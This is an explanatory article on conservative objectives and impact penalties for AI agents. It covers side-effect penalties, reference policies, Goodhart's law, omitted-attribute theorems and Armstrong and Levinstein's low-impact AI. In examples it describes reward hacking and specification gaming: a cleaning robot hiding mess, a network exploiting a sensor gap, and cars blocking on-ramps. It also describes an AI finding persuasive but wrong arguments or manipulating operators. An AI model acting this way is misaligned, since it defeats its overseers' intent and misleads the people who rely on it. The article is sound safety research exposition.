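# Conservative objectives and impact penalties: keeping AI agents close to familiar states of the world

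## What does it mean for an agent to push the world off-distribution?

Conservative objectives and impact penalties are methods for making an artificial agent carry out a task without taking the world far from conditions that people already understand. An agent is a program that repeatedly chooses actions to score well on some objective. The people who write or train that objective can check it only against a limited range of situations. A strong optimiser may find its best score well outside that range, where nobody knows whether a high score still goes with a good outcome. Designers of conservative methods assume that the objective has faults and try to limit how far the agent can exploit them. Most of the methods and vocabulary come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards.

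### A robot crossing a living room

Suppose a household robot has to carry a box across a living room. A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase on the floor is whole. An *action* is what the robot does in one time step, such as moving a pace to the left or doing nothing, which researchers call the *no-op*. After each action the room enters a new state, which depends partly on chance, since a cat may wander through. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number the robot receives at every step, say 10 when the box arrives and 0 otherwise.

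Rewards that come later usually count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the 10 points are worth 7.29 if the box arrives in three steps and 5.90 if it arrives in five. The agent's training favours policies with a high *return*, the expected sum of these discounted rewards, so it favours finishing quickly. Turner and Multicore point out in *Impact Regularization* that if a robot is rewarded only for crossing a room, its best policy makes a huge mess as it sprints to the other side.

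The 10 points are a *proxy reward*, the reward the agent is given, which only approximates what people want. The *true objective* is what people want, and nobody has written it down in full. The robot's owner wants the box moved, the vase whole and the cat unhurt, along with many other things the owner would think of only after they went wrong. A proxy may be a formula written by an engineer or a model fitted to human judgements, and either can fail to match the true objective.

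A proxy can fail by omitting something, as with the vase, or by being open to cheating. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might therefore switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) tests a similar case experimentally, where the proxy is the reading of a cheap sensor and the true objective is the work actually accomplished. A standard deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the return of each action), rewarded only by the sensor reading, found two separate ways to exploit the gap between the two. Because the experimenters built that gap into the environment, the result is much stronger evidence about how readily ordinary training finds such gaps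 than about how common they are.

### Meeting the unfamiliar and making it

Faulty proxies stay in use because they work in the cases their designers have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who thinks of specific training scenarios and makes sure the reward leads to the right behaviour in them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the aim is to cut everyone's commuting time. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

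A state is *off-distribution* when it is rare or absent among the states people used to form and check an objective or a judgement. Behaviour can be off-distribution in the same sense. The term is always relative to a particular set of experience, so a factory floor is off-distribution for a robot trained in an office, even if the floor is ordinary to the people who work there. An off-distribution state need not be bad, since a spotless house is off-distribution for a robot that has only worked in filthy ones.

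An agent can end up in an unfamiliar state without seeking it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a hospital robot that moves from dealing with medical staff to dealing with patients. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a crash-prediction program that is trained on summer data and then applied to snowy roads, though the snow would have fallen whatever the program did.

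They contrast the snow with a news recommender that engineers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving off readers whose tastes are hard to guess. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike call the second route *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which the algorithm's behaviour changes the inputs it later receives. Something similar happens in the traffic example. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the self-driving cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely and average speed rose, while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so nothing in ordinary traffic would have shown that blocking a ramp could raise average speed without shortening commutes.

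A version of this problem also occurs in language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons between responses, then train the language model to score well on it. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the comparisons come from one distribution of responses and the optimised model produces another. If longer answers tended to win the comparisons, the reward model may have learned to favour length, and training can push the language model towards long answers unlike any that people compared.

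When snow takes an agent outside its training distribution, the agent faces whatever error training left there. An agent that chooses which states to reach by their proxy scores is more likely to end up where the score is too high. Its search also leads towards extreme scores, where the link between proxy and true objective that held in ordinary cases may break down, a failure known as extremal Goodhart. The remedies also differ, because a designer can change what an agent gains by seeking out strange states but cannot control the weather.

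An agent that never changed its own future inputs would be useless. A cleaning robot is supposed to make dirty rooms clean, and Krueger and colleagues note that a good collision alarm alters its own data by preventing collisions. Learners also do not always act on an incentive to change their inputs. In one of the group's tests, a program had to predict two quantities, and deliberately guessing wrong about one made the other easier to predict later. Programs trained with plain gradient descent did not learn to do this. They often did once the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that replaces weak learners with copies of strong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning over many steps does not need an outer loop, because the return already counts later consequences, and the deep Q-network in the 2026 cleaning gridworld found its exploits without one.

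### Three meanings of "familiar"

If unfamiliar states are the problem, the obvious remedy is to keep the agent near familiar ones, but which states count as familiar depends on the standard used. Suppose the household robot is alone, a window is open, and it starts to rain. If "familiar" means *how the world would be without the agent*, the familiar outcome is a wet carpet, and shutting the window is a departure from it. If it means *what a trusted policy would visit*, the familiar outcome is a dry carpet, because a sensible housekeeper would shut the window. If it means *what the agent's data cover*, the answer depends on whether the training data included storms. If they didn't, both outcomes are unfamiliar, and a cautious robot might phone the owner.

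Each standard gives rise to a family of designs.

- **The world without the agent.** An *impact penalty* subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the agent's changes to the world, which requires what Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call a "default world" for comparison.
- **A trusted policy.** Other designs hold the agent close to a *reference policy*, a pattern of behaviour that people already trust, either by penalising departures from it or, as in quantilisers, by picking at random among its better-scoring actions.
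- **The data.** A further group makes the agent cautious where its knowledge runs out, for example by shrinking the influence of the reward wherever the proxy is likely to be badly wrong, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes.

These approaches overlap. Amodei and colleagues observed that doing nothing can be dangerous, as when a robot suddenly stops while carrying something heavy. They suggested measuring impact against a policy that is safe but not very good at the task, instead of against inaction. This makes an impact penalty much like a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The same formula can also address different problems. Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records, often keeps the agent near those records because they cover too little of the world. Laidlaw and colleagues use similar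 mathematics to address the problem that the reward itself is wrong.

### The vase and the omelette

A useful agent has to change something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use two examples to distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as fast as it can, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but the agent can avoid the vase by taking a slightly longer path, while it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The broken vase is therefore a *side effect*, a change to the world that the task did not require, and the broken eggs are an intended effect.

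A flat ban on irreversible change would save the vase and forbid the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to charge for changes. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The *baseline* $s'_{t+1}$ is the state used for comparison, such as the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure* $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline. One example, relative reachability, is based on how many states the agent has made harder to reach. The *penalty weight* β sets how much the deviation counts against the task reward.

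In the living-room example, suppose the path through the vase takes three steps, the detour takes five, and breaking the vase incurs a one-time penalty of β in present value. The path through the vase is worth 7.29 − β and the detour 5.90, so the robot takes the detour whenever β is above about 1.39. Now suppose making an omelette also earns 10 points after three steps, and breaking the eggs incurs the same penalty. Cooking is worth 7.29 − β and doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot cooks as long as β is below 7.29. Setting β to 3 produces the right behavior in both cases, whereas the robot breaks the vase if β is 1 and doesn't cook if β is 8.

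The agent therefore treats the two breakages differently only because of how the reward gained from each compares with its penalty, and the penalty doesn't depend on what the task required. If the reward for delivering the box is multiplied by ten, the shortcut gains 13.85 points over the detour, enough to make the vase worth breaking at a weight of 3. A long enough detour has a similar effect. Someone has to choose β relative to the size of the task reward, and a value that suits one task may fail on the next.

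### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Designs that rely on a reference policy need a distance between patterns of behaviour, and that takes a little more mathematics. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits over time. Laidlaw and colleagues give a definition equivalent to

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

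The last factor is the probability that an agent following the policy π is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$. The discount gives early visits more weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the total 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that spends its first step in the hall and every later step in the kitchen has an occupancy of 0.1 in the hall and 0.9 in the kitchen. A policy's return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is the average reward under its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under any reward that depends only on states and actions, including one that nobody has written down.

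To compare two distributions, researchers mostly use one of two divergences. Write $P$ for the new policy's distribution and $Q$ for the reference policy's. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log ratio between the two, taken under the first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The *chi-squared divergence*, in the form that Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives, is

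$$\chi^2(P\|Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-1\right)^2.$$

This simplifies to the average of $P/Q - 1$ under $P$. The chi-squared divergence therefore averages the probability ratios themselves, while the KL divergence averages their logarithms.

Let the robot be in one of two places, the hall or the study. The reference policy puts it in the study 1% of the time, and a new policy puts it there half the time. The ratio is 50 for the study and about 0.505 for the hall. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is half of 3.91 plus half of −0.68, or 1.61. The chi-squared divergence is half of 50 plus half of 0.505, minus 1, or 24.25. The gap between the two measures widens quickly as the study becomes a rarer place for the reference policy to be:

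| Time in the study, reference policy | Time in the study, new policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 24.25 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 3.91 | 2,499.25 |

The study becomes a hundred times rarer from the middle row to the bottom row. The KL divergence rises by 2.3, and the chi-squared divergence grows about a hundredfold.

Russo proves the general version for a single action of small probability δ. Under a fixed KL budget, the highest probability a new policy can give that action shrinks only as 1/log(1/δ), while under a fixed chi-squared budget it shrinks as the square root of δ. In the two-room example, with a budget of 1 in either measure, if the reference policy visits a place 1% of the time, a new policy can visit it up to about 36% of the time under KL and 11% under chi-squared. If the reference policy visits it 0.01%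 of the time, the limits are about 16% and 1%.

Both divergences depend on the order of the two policies. Swapping the policies in the middle row changes the KL divergence from 1.61 to 0.64, because the average is then taken over what the reference policy does and gives little weight to the study. In the order used here, both divergences are infinite if the new policy ever does something the reference policy never does.

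## Why would staying near familiar states make an agent safer?

The case for conservative objectives rests on four claims.

1. An agent that optimises a proxy reward hard tends to reach states where the proxy and the true objective come apart.
2. People judge unfamiliar states less reliably than familiar ones, so they may not notice when this happens.
3. Some changes are permanent, so people who notice late can't always put things right.
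4. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so most large changes to it would make it worse.

If all four claims hold, an agent with a faulty objective should do less damage if it stays near states that people know, but some of the claims have much better support than others.

### Hard optimisation and imperfect proxies

Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures by mechanism. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. Suppose the true value and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A state that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, and a state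 that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. These scores overstate the expected true value, but a higher score still means a better state on average, so this kind of noise gives an agent no reason to stop seeking higher scores.

Extremal Goodhart, the breakdown of the proxy at extreme scores, does give a reason to stay near familiar states. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen, one of which is that people fit too simple a formula to a limited range of cases. Suppose the true value of a robot doing an amount $x$ of floor scrubbing is $x - x^3/300$, because heavy scrubbing wears through the varnish. Its engineers have only seen $x$ between 0 and 3, where the damage term never exceeds 0.09, so they reasonably set the reward to $x$. A robot that can scrub up to $x = 20$ then gets the highest reward, 20, by doing so, but the true value is about −6.7.

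A cap at 3 would have kept the true value at 2.91. A cap at 10 would have produced 6.67, the best possible result, even though that is more than three times as much scrubbing as anyone had seen. Staying in the familiar range avoids the disaster here but gives up more than half of the possible benefit.

The other cause of extremal Goodhart is a change of regime, where the formula is right for ordinary cases but stops holding beyond them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle, a fault that no number of readings from calmer days would reveal.

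In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how often hard optimisation backfires. They generated thousands of small artificial environments, drew a true reward at random for each, and built proxies at various distances from it. As they optimised the proxies harder, the true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their explanation is geometric. The occupancy measures an agent can achieve form a many-sided solid, and some best policy always sits at a corner. A slightly wrong reward usually leads to the same corner as the true reward, so optimising it does no harm, but a more distorted reward leads to a different corner, and the true return can drop suddenly when the agent gets there. Random rewards are a poor model of the mistakes engineers make, so the 19.3% shouldn't be read as a failure rate for real systems.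 The result is still evidence against the idea that every imperfect proxy fails when optimised hard.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

A stronger conclusion follows if the proxy leaves out something people value and everything competes for the same resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes that people want more of, only some of which the proxy covers. Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four values. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these values can total at most 100. The designers reward only ad revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure.

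Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement, which are rewarded, and 7 each for diversity and well-being, which the reward omits. As it optimises, it moves attention from the omitted attributes to the rewarded ones.

| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
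| Highest proxy reward | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early changes increase true utility. Beyond the balanced point, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls, eventually to below its starting level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, an agent that maximizes the proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, however low. Among the states that people would still accept, consider the one with the highest proxy score. From there, the agent can score higher by lowering the omitted attribute a little further and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. So the proxy's maximum is never among the acceptable states.

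The theorem assumes that utility and resource use both increase continuously with every attribute, and that the proxy increases with every attribute it covers. It also assumes that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This assumption fails if, for example, people would always swap one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue and both use the same amount of resources. The agent could then trade diversity away forever without leaving them worse off. The loss also depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. In the recommender example it stops at 14.14, because pushing diversity below zero frees no more attention.

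The assumption that the agent can trade any attribute against any other seems the least likely to hold outside the model. In practice, improving one attribute often improves another. A robot that dries out a damp house to protect the furniture also improves the air, even if no one rewarded it for clean air. The theorem also concerns the limit of optimisation, so it doesn't establish how soon the harm occurs.

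The link to conservative objectives comes from two further results in the same paper, since the theorem itself doesn't refer to unfamiliar states. If the agent holds every omitted attribute at its present value, and the proxy is accurate for the attributes it does cover, then each gain in proxy reward is an equal gain in true utility. But this constraint can also prevent any improvement. The recommender above already uses its whole budget, so freezing diversity and well-being at 7 keeps utility at 16.

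The other result allows small trades. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources used. At the start of the recommender example, the sensitivity of revenue is 1/2 and that of diversity is 1/14, so moving attention towards revenue is worthwhile. If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes and the agent wastes nothing, a higher proxy reward guarantees higher utility within some neighbourhood of the present state. The guarantee ends at the balanced point, where all four sensitivities are equal. A designer who checked the system at that point could switch it off or reward something else.

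### When people's judgement fails too

Looking again only helps if people can tell whether the new state is good, and some alignment researchers doubt that they always can. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. Human judgment may fail in the same way, because human values formed in a limited range of circumstances, and people's reactions outside that range may be close to arbitrary.

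Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer might discover that the game has evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Most people have no settled view on whether the player may switch it off, whether saving the game first matters if the player never intends to resume it, or whether an identical copy running on the same machine changes the answer. Refusing to switch anything off isn't a safe default, since the computer might do more good running something else.

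An AI could lead people into this kind of difficulty without being hostile. It might give people powers faster than they can learn to use them well. It might also search for whatever people approve of most and find arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Human approval is then the proxy that the AI has pushed to an extreme.

One reply is that people can also reason explicitly, which has helped them cope fairly well with a world very unlike the one they evolved in, and that they get a warning when intuition and argument disagree. Both points have some force, but intuition and argument can fail together, as in motivated reasoning, and neither has been tested against a system that searches for their weak points. The worry about human judgment rests mainly on an analogy with machine learning, so it supports conservative objectives less strongly than the mathematics of omitted attributes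 does. If it is right, it also weakens the case for the obvious alternative of letting the agent go anywhere as long as people approve.

### Changes that nobody can take back

Suppose a change has a 60% chance of a gain of 10 and a 40% chance of a loss of 20. If the change is permanent, its expected value is −2, so the agent should not make it. If people can see a bad result and reverse it, for a total loss of 1, the expected value is 5.6. The change can then be worth making, even though a bad result is just as likely.

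In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where a person can update the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals, the outcome depends heavily on the robot's speed. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it rewards before the person can respond, and the best plan is to switch it off immediately. The person can be sure of repeated gains only if the robot wastes nothing, leaves the person able to intervene, and moves slowly enough between checks to stay in the neighbourhood where the proxy is reliable.

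Permanence and unfamiliarity are different properties, however. Eating a meal is familiar but irreversible, while painting a wall in a colour nobody has seen before is unfamiliar but easy to reverse. The point about permanence therefore directly supports limiting irreversible changes. It supports staying near familiar states only indirectly, because people usually know which changes they can undo in a familiar place and often don't in a strange one.

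### A world that people have already arranged

An intact vase in a busy living room is a clue to what the owner wants. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this observation into an algorithm. A robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been living for some time, and infers which preferences would have led her to leave the room as it is.

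Suppose Alice walks past the vase every day, and would have a 10% chance of knocking it over each day if she didn't care about it. The vase would then have only about a 4% chance of surviving 30 days, but it would almost certainly survive if she were careful. An intact vase is therefore about 24 times as likely if Alice is careful as if she doesn't care. If her route never goes near the vase, it would be intact either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

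The algorithm does the same for a whole range of possible rewards. If $\theta$ is a list of weights on features such as broken vases, and $s_0$ is the state the robot finds, then

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta).$$

The robot chooses the weights that make $s_0$ most probable. It assumes that Alice usually picks better actions and acts almost at random when little is at stake. It then adds the inferred reward to the one its designers wrote.

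Shah and colleagues compared this with two impact penalties in small gridworlds. All three methods kept the robot from breaking a vase that stood in Alice's way. In another room, a toy train ran on a battery that would soon go flat, and the robot's written reward was only for reaching a door. One of the two spare batteries was already gone, so the inference-based robot inferred that Alice wanted the train running and delivered the other. The robots with impact penalties let the train stop, because using up the battery counted as a side effect. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robots with penalties avoided it, but the inference-based robot walked through it. The inference-based robot avoided the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that passed the vase.

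These tests needed hand-picked features and complete knowledge of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later removed much of that need by using learned models. Its algorithm reproduced a specific skill in simulated robots after seeing a single state from an expert's performance. This is good evidence that one state can carry a lot of information, but weaker evidence that an agent could infer everything it should leave alone in a real house.

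*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a plain-language account of the work, uses the same idea to explain why doing nothing is often a good default. If people have already optimised a state, most ways of changing it will be bad. The argument depends on people having optimised the state, and Shah and colleagues give an example where they haven't. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but they evolved to suit the air rather than changing it to suit them, so Shah and colleagues' algorithm wouldn't infer that people want the oxygen there. A crude penalty on all change would protect it, just as it protected the distant vase.

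Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare today's world with one remade by a capable optimiser. An agent that knows nothing about the world or people's preferences, such as a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, would fall over and leave the world about as good as it was. A superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world, which might then look nothing like it does now. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two cases. Under the conditions of their model, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

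Marklund and colleagues assume in their model that the present world is far better than an arbitrarily optimised one. This seems plausible, because people need very particular conditions to survive. Their model restricts what an agent can do, whereas an impact penalty restricts what the agent gains by doing it, so their result supports conservative objectives only by analogy.

### The scalpel, the laser and the acid

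Even if all four claims are true, a rule against unfamiliar states would block good inventions along with disasters. In a thought experiment from the alignment literature, an AI has to cure cancer. It has records of surgeons cutting out tumours, each scored by how few cancer cells remained. The AI can copy the surgeons and use a scalpel, remove tumours more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid.

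| Method | Do the records contain it? | Cancer cells left | Do patients resemble earlier successes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpel | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Laser | No | Fewer | Yes |
| Acid | No | None | No |

An AI that simply maximises the score chooses acid, while one that imitates the surgeons chooses the scalpel and can't do much better than the best of them. Checking whether anyone has used a method before can't distinguish the laser from the acid, because both are off-distribution.

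The AI can do better by checking what else was usually true after a high-scoring operation. Patients tended to survive for years and to thank the surgeon. They also paid more tax over their lives and developed dementia more often, because they lived longer. If the AI maximises the score while keeping these features about as common as they were after past successes, it can still use laser surgery but not acid, because acid kills the patient and so prevents all of them.

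The drawback is that the AI preserves the bad things that usually accompany success as well as the good ones. It might pester patients for thanks, remind them to file their tax returns and avoid any treatment that lowered their risk of dementia. People can correct some of this by telling it which features it may ignore. They might also let it improve a feature gradually, as long as the other signs of success remain. For example, it could reduce a patient's pain, but not by keeping them permanently drugged, because they would lose most of what made the relief worth having.

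The method also depends on what the hospital recorded. If the follow-up ended when patients left the operating theatre, a treatment that killed them a week later would pass. The AI now keeps to familiar results instead of familiar methods, but somebody still has to decide which results to check.

### Objections

A conservative agent protects bad arrangements as well as good ones. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that alignment in general carries a related risk, because tying powerful AI to society's present values and practices could lock in their moral blind spots. The risk seems especially high when an agent infers preferences from the state of the world, since that state mostly reflects the wishes of whoever had the power to shape it.

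Defenders of conservative objectives can answer that the agent restrains only itself, so people can still make reforms or ask it for particular changes. Someone with a messy room can tell the robot to tidy it, although Shah and Krasheninnikov note that the preferences inferred from the mess won't favour tidiness and will conflict with the instruction. They suggest that the robot would ideally notice the conflict and ask. This defence is fairly convincing while agents do a small part of the world's work. It gets weaker as they do more, because people who rely on agents for most tasks will struggle to change anything the agents are reluctant to change.

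Another objection is that the world changes whatever the agent does. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, a toy train moved around a track, and a robot penalised for any difference from the starting state broke the train at once to keep it where it was. Penalising only differences from what would have happened without the robot fixes this case, but new technologies and other people's decisions will still make the world less familiar. To handle such changes, designers need an agent that recognises when its objective may no longer apply, which is the purpose of inverse reward design and of agents that ask for help.

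Finally, familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Laser surgery was beneficial even when it was new. House fires are familiar, and a robot could start one without doing anything unusual. An agent can also stay close to trusted behaviour on average, as measured by KL divergence, and still do something terrible on rare occasions.

The best reason to expect familiar states to be safer is that the agent's objective is less likely to contain mistakes about them. People have had time to find out what goes wrong in an ordinary kitchen, and a careful designer will already have penalised a robot for leaving a pan on a lit stove, but nobody has had that chance with a state no one has seen. How much safer the kitchen is depends on how much of this checking someone has done. A robot kept in a familiar kitchen could still burn the house down if its designer never thought about fire.

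## Can "low impact" be defined without listing everything people value?

A designer who never thought about fire might still prevent one by giving a robot a general incentive to avoid large changes. A house fire is a large change, and so are most disasters, including ones nobody has imagined. If designers could define "large change" directly, they wouldn't have to list everything the robot must not harm.

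Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to write such a definition for an AI far more capable than people. They imagined giving it an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips or filtering spam. A weak AI would filter spam roughly as its users expect, but a very powerful one might shut down the internet. Their AI therefore maximises

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the utility from the task, $R$ is a penalty for impact and μ is the penalty weight.

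The task utility $u$ has to be bounded. If $u$ is the number of paperclips and μ is 1, a plan with a penalty of a million is still worthwhile if it makes two million paperclips. Suppose instead that $u$ reaches 1 at a thousand paperclips and stops rising. If doing nothing scores about 0, the AI never gains by accepting a total penalty above 1, however many paperclips it could make.

### Worlds with and without the AI

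Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact by comparing the future in which the AI runs with the future in which it never switches on. The "on" signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't. The AI estimates how likely each possible future is under $X$ and under $\neg X$, and $R$ measures the difference. The AI sits in a sealed box so that people outside can't see whether it is running and can't react to that information.

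If the gas blocked the signal, the operators would probably try again, and the AI would soon be running in the world that was supposed to lack it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest designing the AI to ignore these later attempts. Later researchers have mostly used other baselines.

A harder problem is that every action changes the future in some way. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter then decides an otherwise tied election. The effect is large, but almost anything could have changed that vote, and nobody could have predicted which candidate the apricots would favor. Armstrong and Levinstein want $R$ to count only predictable differences.

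### Four ways to measure the difference

One of their measures describes the world by billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of these facts go into the same cell, a step called *coarse-graining*. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the penalty is

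$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|.$$

Nobody has to care about any of these variables. The hope is that an AI couldn't start taking over the world without disturbing some of them. But the designers have to leave out variables that depend directly on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use.

This formula can miss a complete change in the future. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall in any of a million cells without the AI, and in any of a different million with it. No cell's probability differs by more than one in a million, so $R$ is 0.000001, even though the two sets of cells don't overlap. Adding up the differences gives 2, the highest possible value. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) had suggested a sum of this kind. Neither version can exceed 2, though Armstrong and Levinstein describe $R$ as unbounded, so μ has to be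 large enough for the penalty to outweigh the task.

In a comment on the 2012 post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI with such a penalty might spread nanotechnology everywhere to cancel out the accidental effects of its existence. Another commenter replied that a bounded $u$ prevents this, as long as the penalty for the nanotechnology reliably exceeds the value of the task and the penalty for doing nothing is almost zero. Yudkowsky doubted that any option would have almost no penalty, since even the radiation from the AI's circuits eventually alters the weather. The reply was that the penalty compares the AI's beliefs. If the AI expects a hurricane to be equally likely on each of ten coasts whether or not the AI runs, the difference is zero, even if running the AI moves the hurricane. This answer is convincing for an AI that can't predict the weather, but less so for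 one that can.

Another measure is based on how much it would matter to learn that the AI had run. Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions and a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of other facts about the world, and define

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\; S \subset \mathcal{F}} \left|\mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, \neg X)\right|.$$

Suppose one function counts living people in billions. If learning that the AI ran lowers the expected count from 8.1 to 8.0, then $R$ is at least 0.1. Counting in millions would make this a change of 100, so the designers also need a common scale for the functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having an AI choose a set likely to contain the utility functions that people have or might have. This brings human values into the definition as a broad range of candidates, without anyone having to say which is right.

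Armstrong and Levinstein also consider treating an AI as low-impact if nobody could later detect that it had run. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace probably had little effect on the present. A perfect reasoner with all the evidence might always detect the AI, so they ask how much of the evidence the reasoner would need before it was ten times as likely under one hypothesis, that the AI ran or that it didn't, as under the other. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 independent records. If each record is twice as likely if the AI ran as if it didn't, four records are enough. If each is only 1.001 times as likely, it takes 2,304. They set $R$ equal to the fraction needed, which is larger for a less conspicuous AI, so $R$ would have to be reversed to work as a penalty.

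Finally, they suggest comparing only the shapes of the two probability distributions, ignoring what the future worlds contain. Without a powerful AI, the future could go many ways. An AI that optimises the world would concentrate probability on a few outcomes, and statistics such as the variance might reveal this.

The KL divergence can't make this comparison. The signal gets through in every world under $X$, and that event has probability zero under $\neg X$, so the divergence is infinite whether the AI takes over the planet or does nothing. Coarse-graining avoids this by putting worlds with and without the AI in the same cell. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention bounded Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes the sum of squared differences in probability. If the two distributions don't overlap, this sum depends only on how concentrated each one is. It is 0.002 when each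 is spread evenly over 1,000 worlds, and rises to 0.101 if the AI narrows the distribution under $X$ to ten. But the sum is the same whichever ten worlds those are, and Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI might optimise the world while keeping the distribution's shape ordinary.

### Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

The simplest way Armstrong and Levinstein suggest for the AI to do something useful is to exempt its output from the penalty. The AI sends a message $O$, and the penalty compares worlds that contain the same message:

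$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)\right|.$$

A backup system sends a random message if the AI is off, so that $O$ is possible in both cases. The penalty then discourages the AI from affecting the world except through its message, but it doesn't protect against the message, which might be dangerously persuasive.

A narrower exemption covers one announced result. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random selector picks one if the AI is off. A year later, the operators announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares a world where the AI's choice won with one where a random choice won, as it would one time in a thousand. The AI is therefore not penalized for picking the winner, but sabotaging the other 999 companies would still count as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against making the announcement the AI's goal,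 since the AI might get the operators to make it some other way.

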